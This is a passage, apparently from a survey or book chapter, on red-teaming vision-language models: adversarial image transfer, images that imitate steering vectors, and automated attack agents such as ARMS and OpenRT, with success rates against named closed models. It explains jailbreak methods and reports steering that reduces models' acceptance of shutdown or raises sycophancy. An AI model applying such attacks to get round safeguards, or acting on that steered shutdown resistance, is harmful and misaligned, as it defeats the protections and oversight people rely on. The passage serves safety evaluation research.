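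An attack that changes the input x therefore affects both networks equally. An attack that adds a change δ directly to the representation does not. It shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If Q is random, the second shift is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. For the best attack on the first network, its average size as a fraction of the first shift is about

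√(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096, a common size for language models with seven billion parameters, that is just over 1 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues propose that images behave like δ. Text reaches every model as the same kind of input, but each model's connector converts images in its own way, so an image reaches the language model as a change to that model's own internal representation.

Their experiments support this. They optimised strings of text on two Prismatic models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The strings succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time on some models and never on others, but they still transferred far more than images had in the same family. They then skipped the pixels and the connector and optimised the numbers that the connector would have passed to the language model, and these attacks did transfer between models. An outsider can't submit such numbers to a closed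 model, so the experiment helps to explain why images fail to transfer but doesn't offer a way around it.

The explanation may be incomplete, since real networks differ by much more than a rotation. In 2024, Rando and colleagues also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which take in images without a connector of this kind. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this.

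### What a surrogate reveals about a closed target

An attack's success rate on a surrogate may be a very poor guide to its success on the target. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested an older attack that optimises an image and a string of text together. It succeeded on 98 per cent of requests on the surrogate. On five other open models it averaged 20 per cent, about half the 41 per cent recorded on those models with no attack. Perhaps the attack spoiled answers that the models would otherwise have given.

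A failed transfer is just as hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded against every model they attacked directly, using an image optimised on that model, but nearly every model they tested resisted images optimised on unrelated models. Tests that used only transferred images would have made these models look robust. A developer with white-box access to its own model can avoid this mistake by optimising images on that model. An outside tester usually can't, and should report a failed transfer as a result for that pair of surrogate and target.

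The result for later versions of a model matters to developers who retest with old attack images. If an image stops working after an update, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or ordinary training may only have made that particular image ineffective. Optimising a new image on the updated model would help to show which happened. Surrogates should be more useful when the target is a lightly modified copy of a public model, because the public model can then serve as a close surrogate.

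Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *TreeTeaming* (2026) tested attacks that an automatic agent composed without gradient-based pixel optimisation. Attacks made for two weaker open models succeeded on GPT-4o 19 and 29 per cent of the time, while attacks made for GPT-4o succeeded on those models about 98 per cent of the time.

The fruit example is a different test because it changes what a model reports seeing rather than trying to overcome a refusal. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on attacks like the fruit example, with success on GPT-4o 23.7 per cent above the best earlier method that also used one change for many images. Attacks that seek harmful answers may not transfer as well.

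### Better transfer in 2026

Cui and colleagues also report a new attack that optimises one image on a single open model with seven billion parameters. The image averaged 32 per cent on three small closed models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), against 20 per cent with no attack.

The gain was larger on open models, but some of it came from the wording, because the attack also rephrases the requests. On four open models not used in the optimisation, plain AdvBench requests succeeded about 6 per cent of the time. The rephrased requests succeeded 25 per cent of the time without the image and 58 per cent with it, so the image accounts for much of the transfer between open models. The comparison on closed models has no figure for the rephrased requests alone, so wording may explain part of the rise from 20 to 32 per cent.

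The judge was a version of the HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had found unreliable. Cui and colleagues also scored answers from open models with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The new attack again outperformed the older ones.

The attack gained little or nothing on two of the leading models of 2025. Success rose from 24 to 26 per cent on GPT-5 and fell from 30 to 20 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about fifty requests, in which case the rise on GPT-5 is a single request. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to both models being far larger than the surrogate. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target.

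These results count against the suggestion by Schaeffer and colleagues that vision-language models may be unusually robust to transferred images. They don't contradict the 2025 experiments, which tested a different, simpler way of optimising the image. Schaeffer and colleagues had said explicitly that other optimisation methods might find transferable attacks. The two older gradient attacks that Cui and colleagues ran for comparison mostly failed to transfer, which is consistent with the 2025 experiments.

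*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent success rates on closed models for images optimised on an open model, at 42 per cent on GPT-5.6 and 47 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test assumes the attacker already has recorded responses from the target, whereas in the 2025 study the program learned nothing from the target before the final trial. A rival attack that writes the request into the image scored 17 and 20 per cent on the same two models. The comparison doesn't include plain requests on either closed model, so it is unclear how much the images raised the success rates.

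## Images that imitate steering vectors

An alternative to the likelihood objective is to target the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. Researchers can shift some kinds of behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to those activations. Two papers from 2025 describe how to search for images that cause the same shift.

### Making a steering vector

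A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a new list of numbers, usually thousands of them. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular method that Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023 for making a steering vector.

The tester collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that doesn't. For refusal, one answer declines a request and the other goes along with it. The tester labels the answers A and B in random order, so that the vector doesn't just record the difference between two letters. A program then runs the model on each question with each answer and records the activations at one layer, at the token where the answer appears. The steering vector is the average difference:

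v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(questionᵢ, answerᵢ⁺) − a(questionᵢ, answerᵢ⁻)]

N is the number of questions, a stands for the recorded activations, and the plus sign marks the answer that shows the behaviour. When the model later responds to a new question, the program adds a multiple of v to the activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + λv

A positive λ pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative λ pushes it away.

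Suppose a layer's activations were just two numbers. On the first question, they are (3, 1) for the refusing answer and (1, 2) for the complying one, a difference of (2, −1). On the second question, they are (4, 3) and (2, 0), a difference of (2, 3). The steering vector is the average of the two differences, (2, 1). If a new request produces the activations (1, 2), adding the vector gives (3, 3) and subtracting it gives (−1, 1). If a larger first number leads the later layers to make refusal more likely, adding the vector makes the model more likely to refuse and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply.

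### Finding an image with the same effect

Adding a vector requires white-box access every time the model runs. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) looked for an image that would remove this requirement. Balakrishnan works for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, and Phute did the work during an internship there. *VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025) later extended the method to a single image that steers several models.

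The program first gives the model a neutral image, such as a grey square, with a set of prompts. It records the activations and adds the steering vector to get a target for each prompt. Then it adjusts the pixels of a new image until the activations come as close as possible to those targets, without adding any vector. The quantity it lowers is, apart from a weight for each layer:

L(image) = Σₖ Σⱼ Σₗ ‖ hₖₗ(image, promptⱼ) − [hₖₗ(neutral image, promptⱼ) + λvₖₗ] ‖²

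The indices k, j and l run over the models, prompts and layers, and the squared double bars mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers. Because one image has to work for all the prompts, it should also work for new ones.

In the two-number example, the target is (3, 3). An image that produces (2.5, 3) has a loss of 0.25. Images that produce (3, 2) and (2, 3) both have a loss of 1, but if only the first number affects refusal, the image that produces (3, 2) has the full effect of the vector, while the image that produces (2, 3) moves that number only half as far. Matching activations is therefore a proxy too, and a low loss doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

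The search needs white-box access to compute the steering vectors and gradients. Once the image exists, anyone who can submit a picture to the same model can use it.

### Results on two models

The researchers tested two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and IDEFICS2-8B, on multiple-choice questions about three behaviours. They used 128 test questions on refusal, 300 on "survival instinct" (how a model reacts to being shut down), and 50 on sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy).

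The score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour divided by the total probability of both answers, averaged over the questions. If the behaviour is refusal and a model gives the refusing answer a probability of 0.3 and the complying answer 0.1, it scores 75 out of 100 on that question. The score differs from an attack success rate because a model that picks the complying answer from a list may still refuse a direct request.

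*VISOR++* reports the following scores. On the shutdown questions, a higher score means the model is more willing to be shut down.

| Behaviour and aim | Model | No steering | System prompt | Steering vector | Image for this model | Image for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | LLaVA | 64 | 70 | 33 | 42 | 35 |
| Less refusal | IDEFICS2 | 52 | 57 | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| More refusal | LLaVA | 64 | 82 | 93 | 83 | 80 |
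| More refusal | IDEFICS2 | 52 | 83 | 82 | 94 | 91 |
| Less acceptance of shutdown | LLaVA | 52 | 50 | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| Less acceptance of shutdown | IDEFICS2 | 46 | 42 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| More acceptance of shutdown | LLaVA | 52 | 61 | 61 | 60 | 58 |
| More acceptance of shutdown | IDEFICS2 | 46 | 65 | 63 | 68 | 63 |
| Less sycophancy | LLaVA | 69 | 67 | 39 | 39 | 62 |
| Less sycophancy | IDEFICS2 | 76 | 76 | 37 | 39 | 58 |
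| More sycophancy | LLaVA | 69 | 68 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| More sycophancy | IDEFICS2 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The images mostly did about as well as the vectors. One image steered both models, even though they have different vision encoders and language models. This is what one would expect from the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose ensemble images also worked on every model used to make them. The shared image was much weaker at reducing sycophancy, where the optimisation had not finished after 20,000 steps.

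Balakrishnan and Phute say that the images substantially outperformed system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. This was true when the aim was to reduce a behaviour, and the prompts meant to reduce refusal even increased it slightly. But prompts were nearly as good as images at increasing refusal in LLaVA and acceptance of shutdown in both models. In the first paper, prompts increased all three behaviours more than the image did. The researchers tried only one short prompt for each aim, and a more forceful one might have done better.

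The first paper reported that images could be much stronger than vectors. On LLaVA, the vector lowered the refusal score from 62 to 50, and the image lowered it to 36. In *VISOR++*, the vector lowered the same model's score from 64 to 33, more than the image made for that model did. The earlier gap probably came from a poorly chosen vector.

A model too confused to tell the answers apart would score about 50, so confusion could explain why the shared image lowers LLaVA's sycophancy score from 69 to 62. A score of 39 is harder to explain by confusion, because at that score the model favors the answer that disagrees with the user.

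The researchers used MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 unrelated subjects, to check whether the images confused the models. LLaVA got 49.1 per cent right with a random image and 49.2 per cent with the shared steering images. For IDEFICS2, the figures were 48.5 and 48.6 per cent. So the images don't seem to reduce the models' general ability, at least when a model only has to choose a letter.

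Writing a full answer is more demanding than choosing one of MMLU's options. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applied steering vectors to a text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it answered open-ended questions. An automatic judge gave the answers an average coherence score of 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the model was prompted for the same behaviour instead. Images that imitate steering vectors could reduce coherence similarly, and MMLU wouldn't reveal it.

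### Results on other models

Balakrishnan and Phute also tried the shared images on seven models that weren't used to make them, and compared each image with a random one. They call the result "weak transfer". With images meant to reduce a behaviour, 17 of the 21 scores moved in the intended direction, three didn't change and one moved the other way. The effect looks real but small. Refusal fell by at most five points, compared with 29 on LLaVA and 23 on IDEFICS2.

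For the three closed models, the researchers couldn't read the probabilities, so they counted how often each behaviour appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. The largest changes were on GPT-4 Turbo, where acceptance of shutdown fell from 39 to 31 per cent and sycophancy from 46 to 39 per cent. The drop in sycophancy amounts to three or four answers out of 50. Images meant to increase a behaviour did so only on the GPT-4 models.

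HiddenLayer's August 2025 post *Visual Input based Steering for Output Redirection (VISOR)*, by Balakrishnan and Phute, warns companies that keeping a model's internals private doesn't protect it from steering. In one scenario, a hidden pattern in a scanned income document makes a bank's model approve bad loans. The post's experiments used only LLaVA, whose weights are public. An attacker could use the method on a product built on such a model, but the later tests on closed models give little support to the broader warning. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the threat, because the post recommends that companies monitor their models' behaviour and HiddenLayer sells software for monitoring AI agents.

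### Advantages for a tester

A developer testing its own model has white-box access, so weak transfer matters less. For that developer, steering has some advantages over the likelihood objective.

Steering doesn't need a harmful target text, since the contrasting answers can be as short as "Yes" and "No". It also suits behaviours that have no characteristic wording, such as sycophancy. A sycophantic answer about history may have no words in common with one about politics, so it would be hard to write a single target response that covers both.

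A steering vector is meant to change one behaviour at a time, in either direction, which makes test results easier to interpret. If one image makes a model refuse less and another makes it refuse more, while its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, the images have probably affected refusal rather than just disrupted the model. Testing both directions is also useful because a model can fail by refusing too much.

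The effect is also graded, so a tester can increase the multiplier gradually and record how strong the steering must be to change an answer. Two models that both refuse a request might need very different steering strengths before they comply, and an ordinary attack that failed on both would not reveal the difference. Each image has a fixed strength, so a graded test with images would need a series of them.

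### How reliable the vectors are

All of this assumes that the vector controls the behaviour it is named after. The studies that examined this assumption most closely used text-only models.

Tan and colleagues made vectors for 40 sets of questions and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed as the multiplier increased. The effect varied widely, and in several sets the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions.

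An average score can hide the fact that a steering vector lowers the score on some questions. If a vector raises the score by 30 points on 60 per cent of the questions and lowers it by 20 points on the rest, the average rises by 10 points and the vector seems to work. The two VISOR papers report averages of this kind.

Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", rather than on the behaviour itself, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these answer formats when they made the vectors. A tester could therefore conclude that a model is easy to make sycophantic when the result partly reflects how easy it is to push the model towards "B".

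They also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes, for example when an added instruction encourages or discourages the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones too. The rank correlation between vectors' effectiveness on the original and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the same order. But the effects were weaker on average, and vectors carried over better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That is a problem for red-teaming, which often aims to push a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

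In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions and found that vectors worked more reliably when the differences they were averaged from pointed in similar directions. This could help a tester predict whether a vector will work. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. In the two-number example, the differences (2, −1) and (2, 3) have cosine similarities of 0.60 and 0.87 with their average, so the two questions give somewhat different directions for refusal inside the model.

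Braun also found that vectors worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours and found no relation between separation and success (a correlation of −0.05). But they measured the distance between the two groups' averages, which doesn't show how much the groups overlap, and they scored open-ended answers instead of multiple-choice ones. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

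The type of behaviour mattered more in their results. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering scored 91 for personality traits and 71 for misbehaviour such as deception and sycophancy, while prompting the same model scored 88 and 69. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51 and prompting 89, perhaps because a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply facts about the life of someone like Marie Curie. This is fairly good news for testers, who care more about deception than about imitation of public figures.

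Bas and Novak also found that as the multiplier increased, most behaviours became stronger and then weaker, while the answers steadily lost coherence and relevance. A tester who tried only a large multiplier might see little of the behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model resists it.

### From internal changes to ordinary inputs

Even a reliable steering vector shows only what happens when someone changes the model's internal activations. Most users can't change them, so a tester needs to know whether an ordinary input could have the same effect.

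*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost always puts a language model into an internal state that no text prompt can produce. This is plausible because prompts consist of separate tokens and can reach only scattered points in the space of possible activations, whereas a steering vector can move the activations anywhere. The paper reports attempts to reproduce the steered states with prompts on three open models, and concludes that success with steering doesn't imply a weakness that people who can only prompt the model could exploit.

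But the mathematical result concerns exact states, and different states can lead to the same answer. In the two-number example, a prompt that produced (3, 0) would make refusal as likely as the steered state (3, 3) does. The result also concerns text, whereas an image's pixels can vary almost continuously. The images in *VISOR++* didn't need to match the steered activations exactly to have a similar effect.

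Researchers can also measure whether the success of internal attacks predicts the success of ordinary ones. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did so in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of the text-only model Llama 3 8B Instruct that had been trained to forget potentially dangerous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only text prompts and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. They measured success by how many more biology questions the model answered correctly.

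Model versions that were vulnerable to changes in their activations also tended to be vulnerable to the best text attack. Fine-tuning (briefly training the model further) recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions, so it can serve as a cautious estimate of what a text attack might achieve.

The 65 models provide weaker evidence than 65 independent models would, because nearly all of them were snapshots from different stages of training with the same eight methods, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that they are not independent. The correlations were weaker for an attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and most of the researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. Nine models chosen to test refusal instead of forgetting showed no clear correlation between tampering and text attacks, although nine is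 too few to rule one out.

Text attacks also predicted one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so a tester who has already run some of them gains only a little from tampering. In a comparison using four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results raised the correlation between the predicted and actual success of the strongest text attack from 0.77 to 0.83. The study's changes to activations also differed from steering vectors. A program optimised them directly to draw out the desired answers, so they may predict text attacks better or worse than an averaged vector would.

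*VISOR++* reports scores for vision-language models steered by vectors and by images made to imitate them. In the six cases where a vector moved the score by more than 20 points, the image made for that model moved it by between 19 and 42 points. In the two cases where the vector moved it by less than four points, both attempts to increase sycophancy, the image moved it by less than one point. Some agreement is inevitable, because each image was optimised to copy a vector. An attacker who optimised an image for a different target might still make these models more sycophantic.

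## Agents that search for attacks on vision-language models

Gradient methods and steering vectors both require access to the model's weights. With a closed model, a tester can have a language model invent attacks, read the target's replies and try again, much as a person would. Researchers call such a system an agent because it chooses its own next step. It needs only black-box access, so the tester can attack a commercial model directly, without a surrogate.

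Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMS*, describe a particularly elaborate agent for vision-language models. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From a written rule to an attack

A tester can give ARMS a specific harmful request or only the definition of a risk, such as the EU AI Act's description of manipulative systems. If given a definition, ARMS uses a language model to write requests that fit it, filters out those that are too similar, and uses the rest as test goals. People still have to define the risk, but they don't have to think of every harmful request it covers.

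The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, then chooses from 17 attack algorithms in five families: visual perturbation, typographic transformation, visual context cloaking, visual reasoning hijacking and visual multi-turn escalation. Each algorithm is a separate program behind a common interface, so a tester can add another without changing the rest.

At each turn, the agent either applies an algorithm to its current image and text or sends them to the target. It can apply one algorithm to the output of another, or combine the image from one attack with the text from a second. A judge (GPT-4o again) scores the target's reply against a rubric. If the score is too low, the agent reads the judge's feedback and revises the attack. The search ends when an attack succeeds or after 30 turns.

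The agent therefore uses the judge's score as its proxy objective. It has no gradient to show which change would raise the score, so it has to work out from the reply what went wrong. When Chen and colleagues removed ARMS's instructions to reason before acting, its result on one test fell from 95 to 83 per cent.

### A memory that discourages repetition

Automatic attackers tend to find one trick that works and then repeat it, as the question-writing model of Perez and colleagues did with the word "invisible". Researchers call this mode collapse. To discourage it, ARMS stores past attacks in a grid with a row for each risk category and a column for each algorithm. Each attack goes in the column of the algorithm that contributed most to it, and each cell holds only one attack. A new attack replaces the one in its cell only if the judge scored it higher.

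Suppose the grid has rows for fraud and privacy, and columns for algorithms A and B. The first attack on a fraud goal uses A and scores 3 out of 5, so it goes into the cell for fraud and A. The second also uses A and scores 5, so it replaces the first. The third uses B and scores 4, so it gets its own cell, even though the grid already holds a better attack for fraud. If A keeps producing attacks that score 5, a simple list of the best few would soon contain only those, but the grid would still keep the attack that used B.

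When the agent starts on a new goal, it ignores this memory with probability ε and explores afresh. Otherwise, it retrieves the few stored attacks whose risk category and request are most similar to the new goal. This is called an epsilon-greedy rule, and in ARMS the value of ε falls as the run continues:

εᵢ = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) × e^(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is the number of the goal, and λ controls how quickly exploration declines. Chen and colleagues lower ε from 1 towards 0.1, with λ set to 1. The agent therefore always explores on the first goal. The probability of exploring falls to 0.43 on the second goal and 0.22 on the third, and is close to its minimum by the fifth. In a run of 60 goals, the agent would start without the memory about seven times.

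The memory seems to help. On 60 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, ARMS scored 95.2 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues switched the memory off in two ways, by retrieving nothing and by keeping ε at 1, and the scores fell to 89.4 and 86.0 per cent. The two settings are equivalent, so the difference suggests that results vary by a few points from run to run. The memory's benefit of six to nine points is larger, though the researchers also used these 60 requests to choose the memory's settings.

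### Results on five models

Chen and colleagues used requests from three public benchmarks (StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and JailbreakV). They also wrote three tests based on published policies: the EU AI Act, OWASP's list of ten common web security risks, and a report on financial risks from the US regulator FINRA. ARMS generated five requests per risk category for these three tests.

They compared ARMS with several other attacks. The strongest of these were SI-Attack, which uses images, and X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a text conversation together. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the six tests.

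| Model | Plain request | SI-Attack | X-Teaming | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6 | 50 | 34 | 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 33 | 61 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 33 | 19 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 41 | 65 | 88 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13 | 76 | 67 | 95 |

On Claude 4 Sonnet, ARMS exceeded 90 per cent in three of the six tests. The paper's headline gain of 52.1 points is ARMS's average lead over X-Teaming on that model. Its lead over SI-Attack, the best rival there, was 37 points. Across the five models, ARMS led the best rival by 20 to 49 points.

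For the policy tests, the figures are attack success rates in the usual sense, and an attack succeeded only if the judge scored the reply 5 out of 5. For the three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues reported the judge's average score, so a partly harmful reply counts as a partial success. On StrongREJECT, ARMS averaged 95 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the judge gave the top score to 78 per cent of replies, according to a separate breakdown.

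Some of ARMS's lead may come from the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues also compared ARMS and X-Teaming on GPT-4o with equal numbers of queries, using StrongREJECT requests. After two queries, ARMS had a success rate of 66 per cent, against 47 per cent for X-Teaming. After four, X-Teaming led by 77 to 75, and after five the two were almost level.

Each search was limited to 30 turns, and most ended earlier. The average length ranged from 3 turns for InternVL3-38B on the OWASP test to 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the StrongREJECT score rose from 25 per cent at the second turn, the earliest at which an attack can succeed, to above 80 per cent by the tenth. In some turns the agent only revises the attack, so the number of queries to the target is lower than the number of turns. But the tester also pays for the agent and the judge, and Chen and colleagues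 warn that robust targets can make a search slow and expensive.

With text-only algorithms, ARMS still scored 88.5 per cent on StrongREJECT against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about seven points below the full version. Against GPT-4o, its score fell by about eight points on StrongREJECT and four on the EU AI Act test. A text-only attacker could therefore also have exploited many of the weaknesses ARMS found.

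Because ARMS adapts to its target, no two models face the same attacks. To get a repeatable comparison, Chen and colleagues collected successful attacks into ARMS-Bench, which has 30,000 items in 51 risk categories, and chose 1,020 of them as a fixed test. This test is much less demanding than the adaptive attacks. Claude 4 Sonnet failed on 35 to 54 per cent of the items in each of the test's four parts, but its failure rate was 74 to 96 per cent when ARMS could adapt to it.

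Developers can also train models on the collected attacks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3-38B on 2,000 items from ARMS-Bench and 4,000 harmless examples. ARMS's success rate in a fresh search then fell from 88 to 29 per cent on the EU AI Act test, but only from 98.5 to 70 per cent on StrongREJECT.

### Other ways to search

*TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that concentrates on learning from failed attacks, whereas ARMS learns mainly from successful ones. The system gives a language model eight examples for a category of harm. The model then writes a prompt and a description of a picture, which an image generator draws. If the target's reply is safe, a classifier identifies what kind of reply it was, such as a refusal or a change of subject. The system looks up advice for that kind of reply in a prepared table, and the language model uses it to revise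 the attack. Because the system adds this advice to the language model's own prompt, a method called in-context learning, the model's weights don't change.

TRUST-VLM succeeded in 95 per cent of 200 rounds on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 82 per cent on GPT-4o, with up to 50 revisions per round. For most kinds of harm on LLaVA, the success rate reached about 90 per cent after ten revisions and then levelled off. Writing the text for a successful test took 70 seconds on average, and generating the image took another six. This is fast compared with a person, but the paper lists the computation needed for repeated revision as the method's main limitation.

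*TreeTeaming* describes a search for general strategies as well as individual attacks. A language model arranges its ideas in a tree, with broad approaches as branches and specific strategies as leaves. It begins with a few strategies, tries them on 50 harmful questions and records how often each one works. In each later round, the program either refines one promising strategy or adds a new one that should differ from those already in the tree.

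The program refines a strategy only if its success rate is above a threshold. Otherwise, it looks for a better one. The threshold falls as the tree grows, from 32 per cent with three strategies to 24 per cent with six. The program can refine each strategy only twice, which stops it from spending the whole run on one idea.

The tree worked better than a flat list of strategies. On GPT-4o, the same program's success rate was 88 per cent with the tree and 72 per cent with the list. Many strategies in the list turned out to be variations on one approach, which the paper calls "strategy collapse". On two open models that were easier to attack, the tree raised the success rate by only two and four percentage points.

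Strategies also carried over to new targets better than finished attacks did. New attacks built from strategies found on the open model DeepSeek-VL worked on GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for the finished attacks. The program could revise the new attacks using GPT-4o's replies, so the higher figure doesn't measure transfer in the strict sense. Reusing an old tree could still save a tester much of the work of a search.

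*FERRET*, from Meta, extends the search to conversations. The attacking model reads a policy and a record of earlier attempts, writes an opening message and continues for up to three turns, mixing images and text. It can also propose new strategies. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, 21.7 per cent of its conversations produced a violation, compared with 18.1 per cent for GOAT, an earlier system that holds conversations but doesn't learn better openings.

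FERRET's rates are lower than those of ARMS, but the two are not directly comparable. FERRET's rate is the share of 3,900 generated conversations that contained a violation. ARMS's rate is based on the outcome for each goal after up to 30 turns of revision, so one success may follow many failed attacks. FERRET's success rate rose to 33.0 per cent when the attacking model saw only earlier successes and fell to 16.2 per cent when it saw only failures. Learning only from successes may also lead to mode collapse.

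### One test bench for many attacks

Results from separate papers are hard to combine even when they test the same attack on the same model. SI-Attack scored 31 per cent on GPT-4o with Chen and colleagues' StrongREJECT requests and 69 per cent in *TreeTeaming*, which used different requests and a different judge. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by putting 37 published attacks into one open-source program. A tester selects the target, requests, attack, judge and scoring separately in a configuration file.

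They ran the attacks on 20 models, most of them leading models of late 2025, using requests from HarmBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote or revised the attacks where a method needed a helper, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Ten models received only text attacks, while the other ten also received nine that use images, for a total of 35 attacks each. The following results, in per cent, are for three of those models.

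| Attack | Uses images | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | No | 99 | 74 | 100 |
| X-Teaming | No | 75.5 | 47.5 | 86.5 |
| JOOD | Yes | 65 | 38 | 56 |
| IDEATOR | Yes | 31.5 | 17 | 80 |
| MML | Yes | 4.5 | 75 | 40.5 |
| RedQueen | No | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average of all 35 | | 22.9 | 13.4 | 33.3 |

IDEATOR (2024) was an early system in which one vision-language model attacked another with the help of an image generator. EvoSynth, the most successful attack in OpenRT's comparison, uses several agents to write and improve attack programs. Several people worked on both OpenRT and EvoSynth, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

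The average attack success rate across all 20 models was 49 per cent, but it depended heavily on the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average of any model, yet MML succeeded against it 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent against GPT-5.2. A tester who used only MML would therefore have ranked GPT-5.2 as the more robust of the two.

Wang and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that images often get past safeguards built for text, but only for some models. The nine image attacks averaged higher than the text attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 (19 per cent against 11 per cent) but lower on GPT-5.2 (15 per cent against 26 per cent).

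OpenRT also recorded the resources each attack used, and the attacks that used the most often achieved little in return. Against GPT-5.2, the text attack GPTFuzzer made 9,705 calls and used 9.4 million tokens, but succeeded on only 11 per cent of requests. ICA, which fills in a template, succeeded on 14 per cent with fewer than 200,000 tokens. X-Teaming succeeded on 75.5 per cent with somewhere between 1.6 and 3.3 million tokens.

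These figures also show that the test bench doesn't give every attack the same number of attempts. It uses the same requests, judge and helper model throughout, which removes several common obstacles to comparing success rates. But the helper model's output is partly random, so a second run would produce different attacks. Some low scores may also reflect how well a method works inside OpenRT. AutoDAN-Turbo never succeeded against Llama 4 Scout, which many simpler attacks broke more than 80 per cent of the time.

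### Measuring variety

Papers on attack agents usually report diversity as well as success, because a search that breaks a model a thousand times in the same way has found only one weakness. ARMS measures diversity with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of two attacks' lists, averaged over all pairs of attacks. If three attacks have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their score is the average of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, which is 0.4.

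ARMS scored 0.423 for diversity and X-Teaming scored 0.216, hence the claim that ARMS's attacks are 95.83 per cent more diverse. But the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. X-Teaming uses no images, so Chen and colleagues compared lists that describe an image and a text with lists that describe only a text. ARMS's score is 44 per cent higher than that of SI-Attack, which does use images and scored 0.294.

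OpenRT's measure has the opposite weakness, because it uses a text model to compare attacks and so misses differences between their images. Wang and colleagues report that JOOD produces "virtually identical prompts", with a diversity close to zero. *TreeTeaming* explains that JOOD always uses the same text and varies the picture. The diversity of its pictures is 0.405, higher than that of several other image attacks.

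Diversity scores also depend on which attacks are counted. FERRET's comparison counts all attacks, and the least successful system, FLIRT, was also the most diverse. Random sentences would score well on this measure. OpenRT counts only successful attacks, which avoids this problem but leaves little to measure when a method rarely succeeds. It reports almost no diversity for Rainbow Teaming, a method designed for variety, on GPT-5.2, where the method's 0.5 per cent success rate probably represents a single success.

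A simpler check is to count how often each strategy appears. In ARMS-Bench, three of the 17 algorithms account for 55 per cent of the 30,000 attacks, and the three least used account for 62 attacks in total. Chen and colleagues had balanced the collection by risk category but not by algorithm. The grid may have kept rare strategies in memory, but they remained rare among the successful attacks.

Making attacks more varied can also lower their success rate. With one example in its prompt instead of eight, TRUST-VLM succeeded slightly more often (97 per cent instead of 95), but its text diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.71 and its image diversity from 0.50 to 0.39. *TRUST-VLM* keeps the eight examples, which makes sense if the aim is to find many weaknesses.

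### The judge that steers also counts

In ARMS, the judge that guides the search also decides whether it succeeded. If the judge tends to score some kind of harmless reply too high, the agent can learn to elicit such replies, and the results will count them as successes. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a search that stops at the first success will also stop when the judge wrongly reports one.

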